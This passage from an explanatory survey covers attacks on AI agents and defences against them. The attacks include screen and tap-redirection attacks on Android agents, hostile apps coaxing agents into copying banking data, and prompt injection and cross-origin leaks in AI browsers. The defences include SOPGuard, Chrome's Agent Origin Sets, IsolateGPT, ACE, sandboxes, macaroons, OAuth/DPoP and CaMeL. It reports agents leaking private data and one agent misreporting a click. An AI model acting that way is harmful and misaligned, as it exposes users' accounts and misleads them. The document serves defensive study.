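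Some of these flaws are easy to fix. MobA largely avoided the altered-screenshot attack because it sends each image straight to the computer without saving it on the phone. Safer handling of commands would entirely block the route to the computer. The hidden corners have no complete fix in software, because a rectangular screenshot includes areas that the non-rectangular display can't show. The projects had no private channel for security reports, so the researchers used public contacts and outside reporting services, and promised to add any fixes to later versions of the paper.

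The study shows that the attacks are feasible but doesn't measure how common they are. It covers only Android agents that weren't made by the phone's manufacturer. It also assumes a malicious app is already installed, so people who install apps only from carefully vetted stores face less risk.

### The gap between seeing and acting

Even an accurate screenshot goes out of date while the model processes it. Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use" because something changes between when a program checks it and when the program acts on the result. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) points out that an agent has no continuous view of the screen, so it misses changes that would make a person stop.

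In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Qian, Qian and colleagues measured the gap in Android agents and found that it averaged 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and task. Their attack, called action rebinding, starts when a user asks the agent to do something in the hostile app, such as write a note. The agent chooses a harmless button there. Before the tap arrives, a different app comes to the front, and the tap presses whatever is now in that spot.

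Android lets one app open another without special permission, so the hostile app needed no direct access to messages, photos or payments. Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents on 15 tasks, including sending a text message, installing an app and making a purchase. Redirecting a single tap worked every time, and each agent carried out at least 10 of the 15 tasks. The attacker had to know the target app's layout and the agent's usual speed, but could learn both on a similar phone. Some of the longer attacks also used permission to post notifications, which Qian and colleagues treat as an ordinary permission, although one malware scanner rated it dangerous.

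Confirmation screens were much less effective when the hostile app had first shown the agent a plausible reason for deleting files. Agents refused to confirm a deletion in 59 of 60 trials when the app had shown something unrelated, but confirmed it in 34 of 60 when the app had shown such a reason. In the latter trials, the confirmation rate ranged from 3 in 10 for Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent to 10 in 10 for AutoGLM.

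A redirected tap can succeed even against a better model, because the model made the right choice for the screen it saw. A filter for hostile instructions would find none. An agent that notices it is in the wrong app usually goes back to the hostile one and tries again, which gives the attacker another chance. Restricting an agent to a list of approved apps also gave the attacker another chance, because the agent returned to the hostile app more directly.

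Desktop agents have a similar delay. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. When a window appeared over the order button on a mock checkout page after the screenshot, Claude clicked the window in all 45 trials. GPT-4o clicked it in 57.8% of trials. Qwen3.6-plus never did, but only because it aimed slightly too low. Xu expects that an attacker who knew where Qwen usually clicks could move the window there.

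The desktop result is less alarming than the phone result in one respect. Xu's attacker already runs code under the user's account, so the "already compromised" objection applies. On a phone, the hostile app could not send the message or make the purchase without the agent.

One defence is for the agent to check the screen again just before it acts. Xu built a check that compares the screen and the open windows with the earlier screenshot. It stopped all 180 attacks that used windows or overlays and added less than a tenth of a second of delay. *From Assistants to Adversaries* reports a similar result for Mobile-Agent-v2. Attacks using transparent windows and pop-ups always worked at first, but never worked after the researchers added a check before each action and matched taps more closely to screen elements. In both tests, the researchers had designed the attacks themselves. Such checks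 also shorten the time an attacker has but don't eliminate it, since the screen could still change between the check and the tap.

Xu's check caught almost none of the attacks that changed a web page without changing its appearance. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in which a page's content changes but its layout stays the same, so a browser agent that has checked a price against the user's budget may buy at a higher one. Ordinary pages also change as they load and refresh, so this can happen without an attacker.

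### An app that asks for more than the task needs

A hostile app may be able to get private data by openly asking the agent for it, without having to hide anything or exploit a race condition. *Who Asked for My Data?* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) studied apps that do this. In its main example, a user asks the agent to check on a refund in a shopping app. The app says it must first verify the user's account, and the agent opens the banking app, reads the card number and balance, and types them into the shopping app.

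The shopping app never opens the banking app's files, so the phone's protections work correctly throughout. In other versions, the agent shares a document with the hostile app or grants it permission to read the user's contacts. That permission can outlast the task, so the app can keep reading the contacts.

The researchers ran nine agents with five models on Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS. The hostile app obtained the data in 94.44% of 14,650 runs. The agents refused or cancelled in about 2.4% of runs, and the other attacks failed because the agent got stuck or ran out of steps. None of the models was among the strongest available that month, and some were lighter ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a stronger model might refuse more often.

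An attack is more likely to work when the app can withhold the result until the agent complies. Among attacks that had worked on one agent, only 51.92% still worked when the app let the agent skip the app's request and finish the task anyway. An agent that tries hard to complete its task has a reason to comply, and honest apps sometimes require verification too. The model must decide whether the user would accept this particular requirement, and the user's original instructions may not make that clear.

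The defences helped unevenly. Adding one sentence to the user's request that forbade granting new permissions or using personal data from other apps cut the attacks' overall success rate from 94.22% to 50.12%. Success fell from 94.71% to 14.71% for attacks that tried to make agents grant permissions, but agents still copied data from one app to another in 76.36% of cases. General advice about privacy in the agent's standing instructions made almost no difference.

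Apps that hold private data can also block screenshots. In tests with one model, this stopped the attacks completely on HarmonyOS and more than halved them on Android, but had no effect on iOS, possibly because agents can read the screen's contents another way. Blocking screenshots also stops the agent from reading the data when the user wants it to. Wu, Peng and colleagues recommend that a trusted part of the system check each transfer against the task and ask the user about anything the task doesn't require, through a prompt that the agent can't answer.

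### Are agents built into the phone safer?

Most of these results come from agents that people add to a phone, and they may not apply to assistants that the phone's maker builds in. Built-in assistants can use private system functions and don't need a debugging connection. Zhang and colleagues say these assistants need a separate analysis.

*From Assistants to Adversaries* has the most direct evidence. Four of its nine agents were commercial products, which the paper calls Agents A to D, but it is inconsistent about which of them were built in. Agents A and B most likely were, because only they sent taps through low-level system functions. Neither followed malicious instructions or text planted on the screen in any trial, and both resisted the transparent windows. Agent A also resisted the pop-ups, but the pop-ups succeeded against Agent B in all ten trials.

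These agents seem to have resisted planted text because they follow fixed scripts for many tasks and leave fewer decisions to the model. The scripts also made them brittle. When a hostile app altered the description of the screen layout that they rely on, both agents failed every time. After testers replaced a genuine app with a counterfeit that used the same internal name, both agents opened the counterfeit. Both also followed forged links into apps and left sensitive information in system logs. Two phone makers acknowledged the findings, and their products may have changed since these 2025 results.

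Newer built-in assistants may resemble the added ones more closely. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) describes ByteDance's Doubao assistant on the Nubia M153 phone, which uses a vision model to read the screen and a system permission to simulate taps. The permission doesn't keep the screenshot up to date, so this design could have the same gap between seeing and acting, though Doubao may check the screen again before it taps. *ActReal* (2026) mentions a proposed alternative called Aura, which would give each app its own confined agent and check permissions centrally.

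In the MobileProbe tests, Jin and colleagues reached success rates of 85% to 86% on three agents. The results are inconclusive because all three agents ran on emulators, which imitate a phone in software, and none was a phone maker's assistant.

### Local channels that any program can use

An agent also exchanges messages with other programs on the same device, and some of those channels don't restrict who can receive the messages. The only attack by Zhang and colleagues that needed no permission used such a channel. Open-AutoGLM sends the text it is about to type as an Android broadcast, a message that any app can sign up to receive. A hostile app can get a copy of a password or verification code as the agent enters it. MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 use broadcasts only for characters that the standard typing command can't handle, so whether they leak text depends partly on its language. Developers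 can prevent the leak by addressing the message to one app, or by requiring receivers to hold a permission that only the developer's own apps can get.

Desktop programs often talk to each other through local network ports. A tool server that listens on a port and doesn't require a credential can't distinguish the agent's host program from a wallpaper app. Requiring a credential would keep out a confined app, but malware running as the user may be able to read the credential from wherever the host program does.

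Debugging interfaces are more powerful, because they exist to let one program inspect and control another. ADB does this for phones, and Chrome has its own debugging interface. Xu writes that a local program could use Chrome's interface, for example, to alter a page between an agent's screenshot and its click. Users have a reason to leave such an interface on if their agent depends on it, whereas a developer may need it for only an hour.

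The Nx malware of August 2025, described earlier, tried to start the agents on a developer's machine itself, so it didn't need an open port or a debugging interface to reach them. A command-line agent normally treats whoever starts it as the user, and the operating system gives the malware the user's permissions because it runs under the user's account. Another program can't give the approvals that an agent normally requires, but the malware tried to start the agents in modes that skip them. The model might still refuse a task that looks like theft.

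The phone attacks gave a confined app powers it lacked, whereas the Nx malware could already read the files it targeted. Patching the agents' screen handling would not have affected the Nx malware. Removing the malicious package from a machine would have stopped it, but any other program running as the user could try the same thing.

### Why a person at the screen might not notice

Some of these attacks are designed to be invisible. People can't see nearly transparent text or pixels behind the rounded corner of a display, and the web page in Xu's tests looked identical before and after the change. Other attacks are visible only briefly. The fake login screen closes once it has the password, revealing the real app behind it.

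Action rebinding is an exception, because another app does come to the front. A person using the phone would probably notice this and not tap. But people give tasks to an agent so they don't have to watch, and Qian and colleagues suggest that a hostile app could wait until the phone's sensors indicate that nobody is holding it.

An attack can succeed while the agent still finishes the user's task, so the result may look right. Jin and colleagues found that this happened in 46% to 68% of successful attacks that aimed to steal data or make unauthorised changes, counting only tasks the agent could normally complete. The rate was lowest for the smallest model, which more often lost track of the original task, so attacks on more capable agents may be harder to notice.

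Watching the screen closely would help somewhat. Jin and colleagues had ten people rate 20 of the successful attacks from 1 to 5. The planted text scored 4.3 and the fake dialogs 4.7 for looking authentic, but only 3.2 and 3.4 for asking for something reasonable. A user who sees the attack at all is therefore more likely to notice an odd request than a badly drawn window. Reading the agent's account afterwards may not help. In Xu's tests, Claude reported that it had clicked the order button when the click had gone to the attacker's window.

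## What do separate processes and sandboxes contain?

Web browsers faced this problem long before agents did, because they run untrusted code alongside the user's webmail and bank account and have to keep that code away from both. Several agent designs copy browsers' isolation methods, although an agent built into the browser can bypass them.

### How a browser keeps websites apart

The basic rule is the same-origin policy. A page's origin consists of the scheme (http or https), host name and port number in its address, so the http and https versions of one page have different origins. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how browsers enforce the policy. When the browser loads a page, it labels the page's scripts with the page's origin, and it labels each piece of data with the origin the data belongs to. When a script requests data, the browser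 compares the two labels and blocks the request unless all three parts match.

The policy applies only to transfers that software makes by itself. If the employee copies a total from a bank page and pastes it into the expense form, the browser allows it because a person chose to move the total.

Around 2009, many browsers moved page display into restricted processes called renderers, so that an attacker who exploited a bug there could not easily install malware. A privileged browser process handled what the renderers were not allowed to do. However, *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that one renderer could still hold pages from several websites. The browser relied on security checks inside that renderer to keep the pages apart, so a hostile page that took over its renderer could read the other pages' data.

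Site Isolation, which Reis and his colleagues built for Chrome, locks each renderer to one website. If the expense page shows an advertisement in a frame (a page embedded in another page), the browser process compares their addresses and runs them in different renderers because they belong to different sites. If the advertisement's renderer asks for a cookie or saved password, the browser process checks for itself whether the item belongs to the advertiser's site. It also filters out many private files from other sites before they reach the renderer. When a frame moves to a new site, the browser process replaces the old renderer with one for that site.

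Google planned this work as a defence against bugs in renderers, but the discovery of Spectre made it urgent. Spectre is a family of attacks on processors that save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. Wrong guesses leave traces that a script can measure to work out what is stored elsewhere in its process's memory. The attack needs no bug in the browser, so browser makers could not simply patch it, but they could keep other sites' data out of the memory that a hostile script might read.

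Reis and colleagues found that the extra processes increased Chrome's memory use by 9% to 13% in practice and slowed page loading by less than 2.25%. Chrome turned Site Isolation on for all sites on desktop computers in version 67, and since version 77 it has also defended against renderers that an attacker fully controls, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation* page. Phones have less memory to spare, so Chrome for Android uses only partial isolation, and only on devices with at least 2 GB of memory, according to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*.

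Site Isolation has known gaps. A "site" is broader than an origin because it ignores port numbers and subdomains, so pages from two departments under one company domain may share a renderer. Reis and colleagues accepted this because up to 13.4% of page loads use a feature that changes a page's origin while the page is open. Site Isolation also does not protect images and scripts from other sites, and it relies on the operating system to keep processes apart.

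### Why extensions are an exception

Many browser extensions would be useless under these rules. A password manager has to fill in forms on many sites, and an ad blocker has to remove material from other people's pages. Browsers therefore let an extension access multiple sites if it has permission for them.

Since version 92, Chrome has isolated extensions from one another, so the note-taking extension in the expense example should not be able to read another extension's memory. It can still read and change the expense form, using the same kind of permission that BragJack relied on.

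The Claude in Chrome extension has permission to access content on every site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, found that it would run scripts at the user's request, both in the main page and in a frame from another origin. They consider this the most dangerous power a browser agent can have, because anyone who misled the agent could run code of their choice inside another site's page.

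### An agent that carries information between sites

Most browser agents can move data between sites without breaking through any of these barriers. The agent reads one page, keeps the text in its context window and types some of it into another page. Each renderer handles only its own site's data, and no script reads across origins. The browser receives much the same input as when a user pastes in a figure, but no person has decided to move the text.

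In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divided an agent's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat context, outside servers (mainly those that run the model), the websites the user visits, and the wider internet. It sorted unwanted transfers between them into four classes:

- Injection: untrusted material, such as a web page or PDF, enters the chat context.
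- Context in: private data enters the chat context from a site that the user visits.
- Reverse context in: something in the chat context changes the user's browsing data, for example by signing the user in to an account.
- Context out: data from the chat context leaves in a request to the internet.

These transfers do more harm in combination than separately. Injection alone lets a stranger put false information into the agent's answers. An attacker who also has a way to send data out can obtain the conversation. If the attacker can also get the agent to fetch private data, they can obtain information from the user's accounts. Trail of Bits demonstrated all of these attacks on real products. In another test, an agent silently signed the user in to an account that the attacker controlled, where the user might have entered something private. The firm didn't name the products because the vendors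 had declined coordinated disclosure, so outsiders can't check which ones were vulnerable or whether the vendors have fixed them.

Trail of Bits proposes a same-origin policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. With no origins on the list, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one, it could send requests only to that origin, and with two or more it could send none, since nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. This would block most leaks between sites, but also the expense claim if the receipt were in webmail, because the agent has to read one site and write to another.

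### What seven AI browsers allowed

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026, including Atlas in two modes. They built harmless test pages from different origins and asked each agent questions about them. For the tests in the last column of the table, the user told the agent to follow any instructions on the page.

| Product | Read a frame from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Typed into a page for the user | Typed when the page told it to |
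|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
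| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

A "no" may mean that the agent had no means of doing something or that its model declined, and the tests did not always show which. Firefox's agent clearly lacked the means, because it received only the text that the browser put into a visible prompt when the user clicked a button to summarise the page. That text left out frames. Firefox was the least risky product and among the least capable.

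Atlas in Agent Mode could read across origins and followed instructions on the page. This let Roesner and Kohlbrenner steal test data in both directions between an embedded page and the page around it. Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome and Comet had the access this attack needs, but their models refused the simple instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that for products like these, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

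Saved conversations could also carry information between sites. Comet could list facts from test pages it had visited much earlier. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that the agent might repeat a false phone number from a fake bank page when the user later asks for the bank's number, even if it had recognised the page as fake at the time. The page would need no hidden instruction, so a filter for prompt injection would not catch it.

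Google, Microsoft and Brave responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack, and Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the tested products, partly funded the study. The products have probably changed since the study, so the table is better evidence of how widely their designs differed than of what each allows today.

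### How often agents cross origins

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents leak data in this way. In each run, the agent first did a harmless task on a page, such as a bank's or pharmacy's, that contained invented private data. It then did another task on a page that came from a different origin and contained planted instructions. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page.

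Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs. Each pair of page types had only three runs, so the total is more reliable than the result for any one pair. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, had 100 runs per pair. With GPT-5.4 as its model and human-written instructions, its rate ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the pair. When a program refined the instructions over repeated attempts, the lowest rate rose to 31%.

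BrowserOS also leaked data when nobody was attacking it. In one test, a page contained another site's page in a frame, and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. BrowserOS copied data from the framed site every time. It never leaked data when it visited the two pages one after the other and neither had planted text.

Wang and colleagues built a defence, SOPGuard, that makes the agent pass a check like the one scripts face. It labels whatever the agent reads with the page's origin and carries those labels over to any text the model produces from it. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user. SOPGuard eliminated violations on the researchers' own benchmark. It added 2.07% to 5.79% to running time and did not significantly reduce the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks.

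Unlike the rule that Trail of Bits proposes, SOPGuard would let the expense agent finish. But it would ask for confirmation on every claim, because the task requires moving the amount from the mailbox to the form. Wang and colleagues rely on the user to tell that transfer from a hostile one, but an employee who has approved a hundred honest claims may approve the next one without reading it.

### Google's limits on where an agent may go

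Google's published design for Chrome is meant to settle more of these questions before the agent asks the user. In December 2025, Parker described Agent Origin Sets, which give an agent two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read content from origins on the read-only list, and may read, click and type on origins on the read-writable list. Chrome does not send the model content from a frame whose origin is on neither list.

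A component that Parker calls the gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. It never receives the content of web pages, so a page can't influence it directly. If the model tries to visit a new origin, a separate model checks whether the visit fits the task before Chrome allows it. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because a model could hide private data in an invented one.

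Another model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. This design borrows partly from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and the agent has to plan again. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before purchases, payments and messages.

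For the expense claim, webmail could be on the read-only list and the expense site on the read-writable list. A hostile email might then alter the claim, but it could not get the agent to send the employee's mail to a stranger's website. This is safer than letting the agent go anywhere, but it depends on the gating function choosing well, and a model that can make mistakes makes part of that choice.

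Parker wrote that Google's first version used simpler gating that tracked only the read-writable list. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins, which is consistent with that simpler gating. But they asked Gemini to summarise a page or answer questions about it, and the origin lists may apply only when the agent carries out a task. Meanwhile, in late January 2026, Google had added Auto Browse, the mode in which Gemini can type into pages.

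### A separate model for each app

IsolateGPT applies the browser's structure to an agent's tools. Wu and colleagues put each app in its own restricted process, called a spoke, with its own language model instance and memory. A central hub does the job of the browser process. It receives the user's request, chooses an app and passes on only the data that the app needs.

Spokes cannot talk to each other directly. If the mail app needs a file from a cloud drive, its spoke asks the hub for that function. The hub replies with the format a request must follow, asks the user for permission, and passes the request to the drive's spoke. Ordinary code handles these messages, so a persuasive sentence in a message can't change where the code sends it. The hub also compares each request with the plan it made from the user's original query and warns the user if the plan did not include that request.

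Wu and colleagues tried 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a similar system without isolation, where 20.2% succeeded. On IsolateGPT, 7.6% got as far as a permission request, and each request carried a warning. Whether any of these attacks would have succeeded depends on the user. In their case studies, Wu and colleagues assumed that users refuse when they see a warning. But Roesner, who worked on both IsolateGPT and the browser study, cites research with Kohlbrenner showing that people often miss or ignore warnings. To reduce the number of prompts, IsolateGPT lets users give lasting permission for routine exchanges, but never for irreversible actions such as sending an email.

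IsolateGPT completed as many of the benchmark tasks as the non-isolated system, but more slowly. The delay was under 30% for about three-quarters of queries. It grew with the number of apps, and queries that used ten or more took 127 seconds on average instead of 58. In a sample of queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. These measurements used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a prototype that started every spoke from scratch, so a current product's speed and cost might be quite different.

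Attacks that stay within one app are outside IsolateGPT's scope. A hostile email could still mislead the mail app's own model and affect anything the app can do by itself.

### Fixing the plan before reading the apps

In the original tests of IsolateGPT, a ride-hailing app tried to inflate the price that a rival reported, but isolation prevented this. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, made the same kind of attack work. In their other attacks, a hostile app ended the task early, so the user received no price, and a hostile app description kept the rival out of the plan.

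All three attacks exploit models outside the spokes. One model in the hub reads every app's description to choose among the apps. Another reads the apps' results to decide what to do next. Each app runs in its own process, but text from several apps still reaches the same model.

In ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, a model first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, without knowing which apps are installed. For the expense claim, the plan might include steps to find a receipt, convert an amount and file a form. The plan is a short program in a restricted form of Python, and nothing an app later returns can add a step to it.

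ACE then matches each step with an installed app. A model reads the apps' descriptions at this stage, but it only decides whether a single app fits a single step, so an app's description can't exclude a rival app. If several complete plans would work, ACE prioritizes those that need fewer privileges. It also checks the chosen plan against labels for sensitive data. For example, it would reject a plan that sent bank details to an email app that isn't cleared to receive them.

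ACE runs the plan and each app in separate containers, and a central program passes data between them after checking its type. If the currency app is supposed to return a number, the central program passes only a number to the next step. No model reads the apps' output. ACE blocked the three new attacks and all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, a public benchmark of prompt injection through tool results.

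These protections made ACE less useful. With its best pair of models, it completed 75.2% of the harmless tasks in the benchmark. Most failures happened at the matching stage, when the abstract step and the installed app didn't fit together. The tests used models from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones might match apps better. But the rule that no model reads the output would still hinder jobs in which the agent has to read something before deciding what to do next.

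ACE's guarantees are also narrower than its perfect scores might suggest. An app with an attractive description can still be chosen for the plan and return a false exchange rate of the right type. Users supply some of the labels for sensitive data, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the check will miss a leak if a user mislabels something. They exclude attacks in which an app escapes its container or learns about other programs indirectly, as Spectre does.

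### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Coding agents also need more traditional protection, because they run programs they have just written or downloaded. The common barriers differ in how much the confined program still shares with the rest of the computer.

| Barrier | What the program gets | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The computer's usual files and network, minus whatever the rules forbid | The kernel and everything the rules allow |
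| Container | Its own view of the files and network | The kernel and any folders the user connects |
| Virtual machine | Its own kernel on simulated hardware | The physical hardware, the software that runs the virtual machine, and any folders the user connects |

A virtual machine is usually the hardest of the three to escape, because a program that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still doesn't control the laptop's. That difference matters only against an attacker who tries to break out. The fake cryptocurrency servers described earlier used only the access that any program under the user's account has. A plain sandbox that denied them the user's files and clipboard would probably have stopped most of the damage.

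What goes inside the barrier often matters more than how strong the barrier is. Codex's sandbox would not cover the currency server. Moving the host program and all of its servers into one virtual machine would protect the laptop's other files, but the currency server would share that machine with the host program, the access keys and the receipts. The currency server needs its own barrier, with network access only to its source of exchange rates.

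The agent also must not be able to change the sandbox's settings. In the OpenClaw flaw described earlier, a misled model could change the sandbox policy, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped.

None of these barriers limits what the agent can do with access its user has given it. An agent that has a key to the company's source code can still publish the code from inside a virtual machine if the network rules let it reach the service where the code is stored. The barriers also mainly protect the laptop from the agent. Malware already running under the employee's account can often read or change the folders the employee has connected to the container or virtual machine.

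### When separate programs meet in one context

Suppose the company runs the mail connector and the currency server in separate virtual machines. Neither can reach the other's files or memory, but text from both still ends up in the same context if one model reads the full email and the server's full reply.

The agent can avoid this by limiting what it accepts from the server. If the host program accepts only a number from the currency server and keeps the server's description away from the model that handles the mail, the server cannot pass on an instruction, though it can still send the wrong number.

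## What can capability tokens enforce?

A sandbox can keep the currency server out of the employee's files, but it doesn't limit how the agent uses an account that the employee has connected. A capability token can limit that use. It is an unforgeable credential that specifies an object and the actions its holder may take on it, such as filing a claim on the expense site.

### Permission by identity and permission by token

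Most operating systems grant permission by identity. A program's request to open a file contains only the file's name, and the system checks whether the file's access list includes the user account the program runs under. In a capability system, the program presents a token instead, and a program with no token for a file can't make the request.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) disputes the common view that access lists and capabilities are two ways of storing the same table of who may do what. Under an access list, any program can name any file, and the system looks up the permission separately. Access lists also usually refer to whole user accounts, because a list of individual running programs would change constantly. The wallpaper app and the expense agent would both count as "the employee", whereas a capability system could give each its own permissions.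 *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proved that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

Hardy argued that capabilities would have protected the billing file in the original confused-deputy case. They solve less of the expense agent's problem because, although the currency developer has no token for the mailbox, the agent does, and a misled model may use that valid token for the developer's benefit.

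Tokens can still help if each one allows so little that an attacker gains almost nothing by misleading the model, which is the approach Macaroons take. They can also help if the model that chooses which token to use has not read any untrusted text, as in CaMeL.

Contrary to a long-standing objection, Miller and colleagues argue that an owner can take back a capability by handing out access to a relay instead of the object itself and later switching the relay off. They also argue that capabilities don't spread without control, since a program can pass a token only to programs it can already reach. This limit is less reassuring for an agent, which can reach every server connected to it.

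### A macaroon for the expense claim

A macaroon is a token whose permissions any holder can reduce but none can expand. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues built it in *Macaroons* (2014) from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

Suppose the expense site has a secret key K and issues a macaroon that lets its holder file claims for the employee. The host program adds an amount limit, a recipient and an expiry time before it passes the macaroon to the tool that files the form. The site uses K to compute the macaroon's first authentication code, and each added restriction gets a new code computed with the previous code as the key.

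| Who acts | What they write into the macaroon | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Expense site | id: a label for this macaroon | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
| Host program | c₁: amount at most $250 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) |
| Host program | c₂: pay only the employee's payroll account | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) |
| Host program | c₃: expires at 18:00 today | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃) |

The tool receives the label, the three restrictions and s₃, but none of the earlier codes.

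At 16:20 the tool submits a claim for $214, payable to the payroll account. The expense site starts from K, recomputes the chain and gets s₃, which shows that nobody has altered the restrictions. It then checks the claim against each restriction and accepts it. At 16:25 the tool submits another claim, for $2,140. The code still matches, but the amount breaks the first restriction, so the site refuses the claim.

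If an attacker who controls the tool changed "$250" to "$5,000", the recomputed code would no longer match. Deleting the expiry time would require s₂, which the attacker can't work out from s₃. But the tool can add a fourth restriction without contacting the expense site, by computing HMAC(s₃, c₄). It could then safely give the narrower macaroon to a sub-agent.

A macaroon can also require proof from a third party. Birgisson and colleagues describe a login service that confirms a user is signed in and an abuse-detection service that approves the request. The proof is itself a macaroon and may be valid for only seconds. Requiring it could move part of the decision off the laptop, out of reach of malware that can alter an approval box on the screen.

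The restrictions protect the employee only if the host program adds them before an attacker gets the macaroon. Malware that can read s₀ from the host program's files has the unrestricted original. Macaroons also have drawbacks. In practice, only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verifying one requires K, and anyone who has K can create new macaroons. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use them.

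### OAuth tokens as agents use them today

Agents that connect to remote services mostly use OAuth access tokens. Model Context Protocol (MCP) explains that the host program is the client, the MCP server holds the protected data or tools, and an authorization server issues the tokens, consulting the user first if necessary.

An OAuth token has a scope, which lists the kinds of access it allows, such as reading mail. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, points out that only the authorization server can narrow the scope, and only when it issues the token. If the expense agent has a token for the whole mailbox, it can't limit that token to one receipt before giving it to a sub-agent. *AIP* also describes a Google DeepMind proposal for macaroon-based tokens that agents could use when delegating work to one another. Madden shows that OAuth and macaroons can work together, because a macaroon's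 restrictions can include OAuth's standard fields for scope, recipient and expiry.

A token can also name its intended recipient, and since June 2025 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has required host programs to request tokens that do. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens issued for other recipients and forbids them to pass the host program's token on to another service. These rules stop a hostile server from using a token it has received to access the mail provider. They work fully only if the authorization server supports them.

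Naming a recipient doesn't stop a thief who copies the mail token from using it at the mail provider. Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. This is a serious weakness on a laptop where hostile software can read the same files as the agent. Silverfort, for example, found that any process running as the user could read Claude Code's credentials. The Model Context Protocol requires secure storage and recommends short-lived tokens, but malware can steal a new token each time the old one expires.

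Local servers might not use OAuth. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), authorization is optional, and a server that communicates with the host program through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment. The rules on scope and recipient then offer no protection unless the credential has similar limits.

### Binding a token to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell et al., 2023) describes a standard way to make a stolen token useless on its own. The host program creates a public key and a matching private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For every request, the host program uses the private key to sign a short proof containing the time, a unique identifier, the request's method and address, and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature before it responds. A thief who has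 the token but not the private key can't produce a valid proof.

| Credential | Who can narrow it | What a thief can do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bearer token | The issuer | Anything in its scope, from any computer, until it expires |
| Bearer token with a named recipient | The issuer | The same, but only at that service |
| Token bound to a key | The issuer | Nothing without the private key |
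| Macaroon | Any holder | Whatever its restrictions allow |

This protection depends on where the private key is stored. If it is in an ordinary file next to the token, malware can copy both. Fett and colleagues note that apps on a user's device often have protected storage for keys. But hostile code running inside the client can still use the key to sign without copying it, and they see no feasible defence against this within DPoP. Such code can also prepare proofs for later use elsewhere, unless the service requires each proof to include a fresh, unpredictable value.

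The proof doesn't normally cover the body of a request either. It shows that the holder of the key sent a form to the expense site, but not that the amount on the form is the one the agent chose.

Key binding is therefore most useful against a thief who wants to use the agent's accounts from another computer. Such use is one of the main opportunities an agent gives malware already on the laptop. Fett and colleagues also consider key binding more robust than naming a recipient, which many organisations have found too cumbersome. Model Context Protocol's security page requires naming the recipient but adds no requirement of its own for key binding.

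### Attaching permissions to data

The tokens described so far limit what a request may do, but they don't record what influenced it. CaMeL attaches that information to the data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes how it works.

For the expense claim, a "privileged" model would read the employee's request and write a short Python program that finds the receipt, extracts the amount, converts it and files the form. This model never reads the email. A separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads it and returns the amount in euros. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. The dollar amount inherits the records of both the email and the exchange rate.

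Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. A policy might let the claim use an amount from an email but require the payee to come from the employee. It might also stop the agent from sending anything derived from private mail to someone who isn't allowed to read that mail.

Like ACE, CaMeL fixes the plan before any model reads the tools' output, but it lets a second model read that output. CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted, and the privileged model uses them to write the program. A poisoned description from the currency server could therefore influence the plan unless someone vetted it first.

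### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

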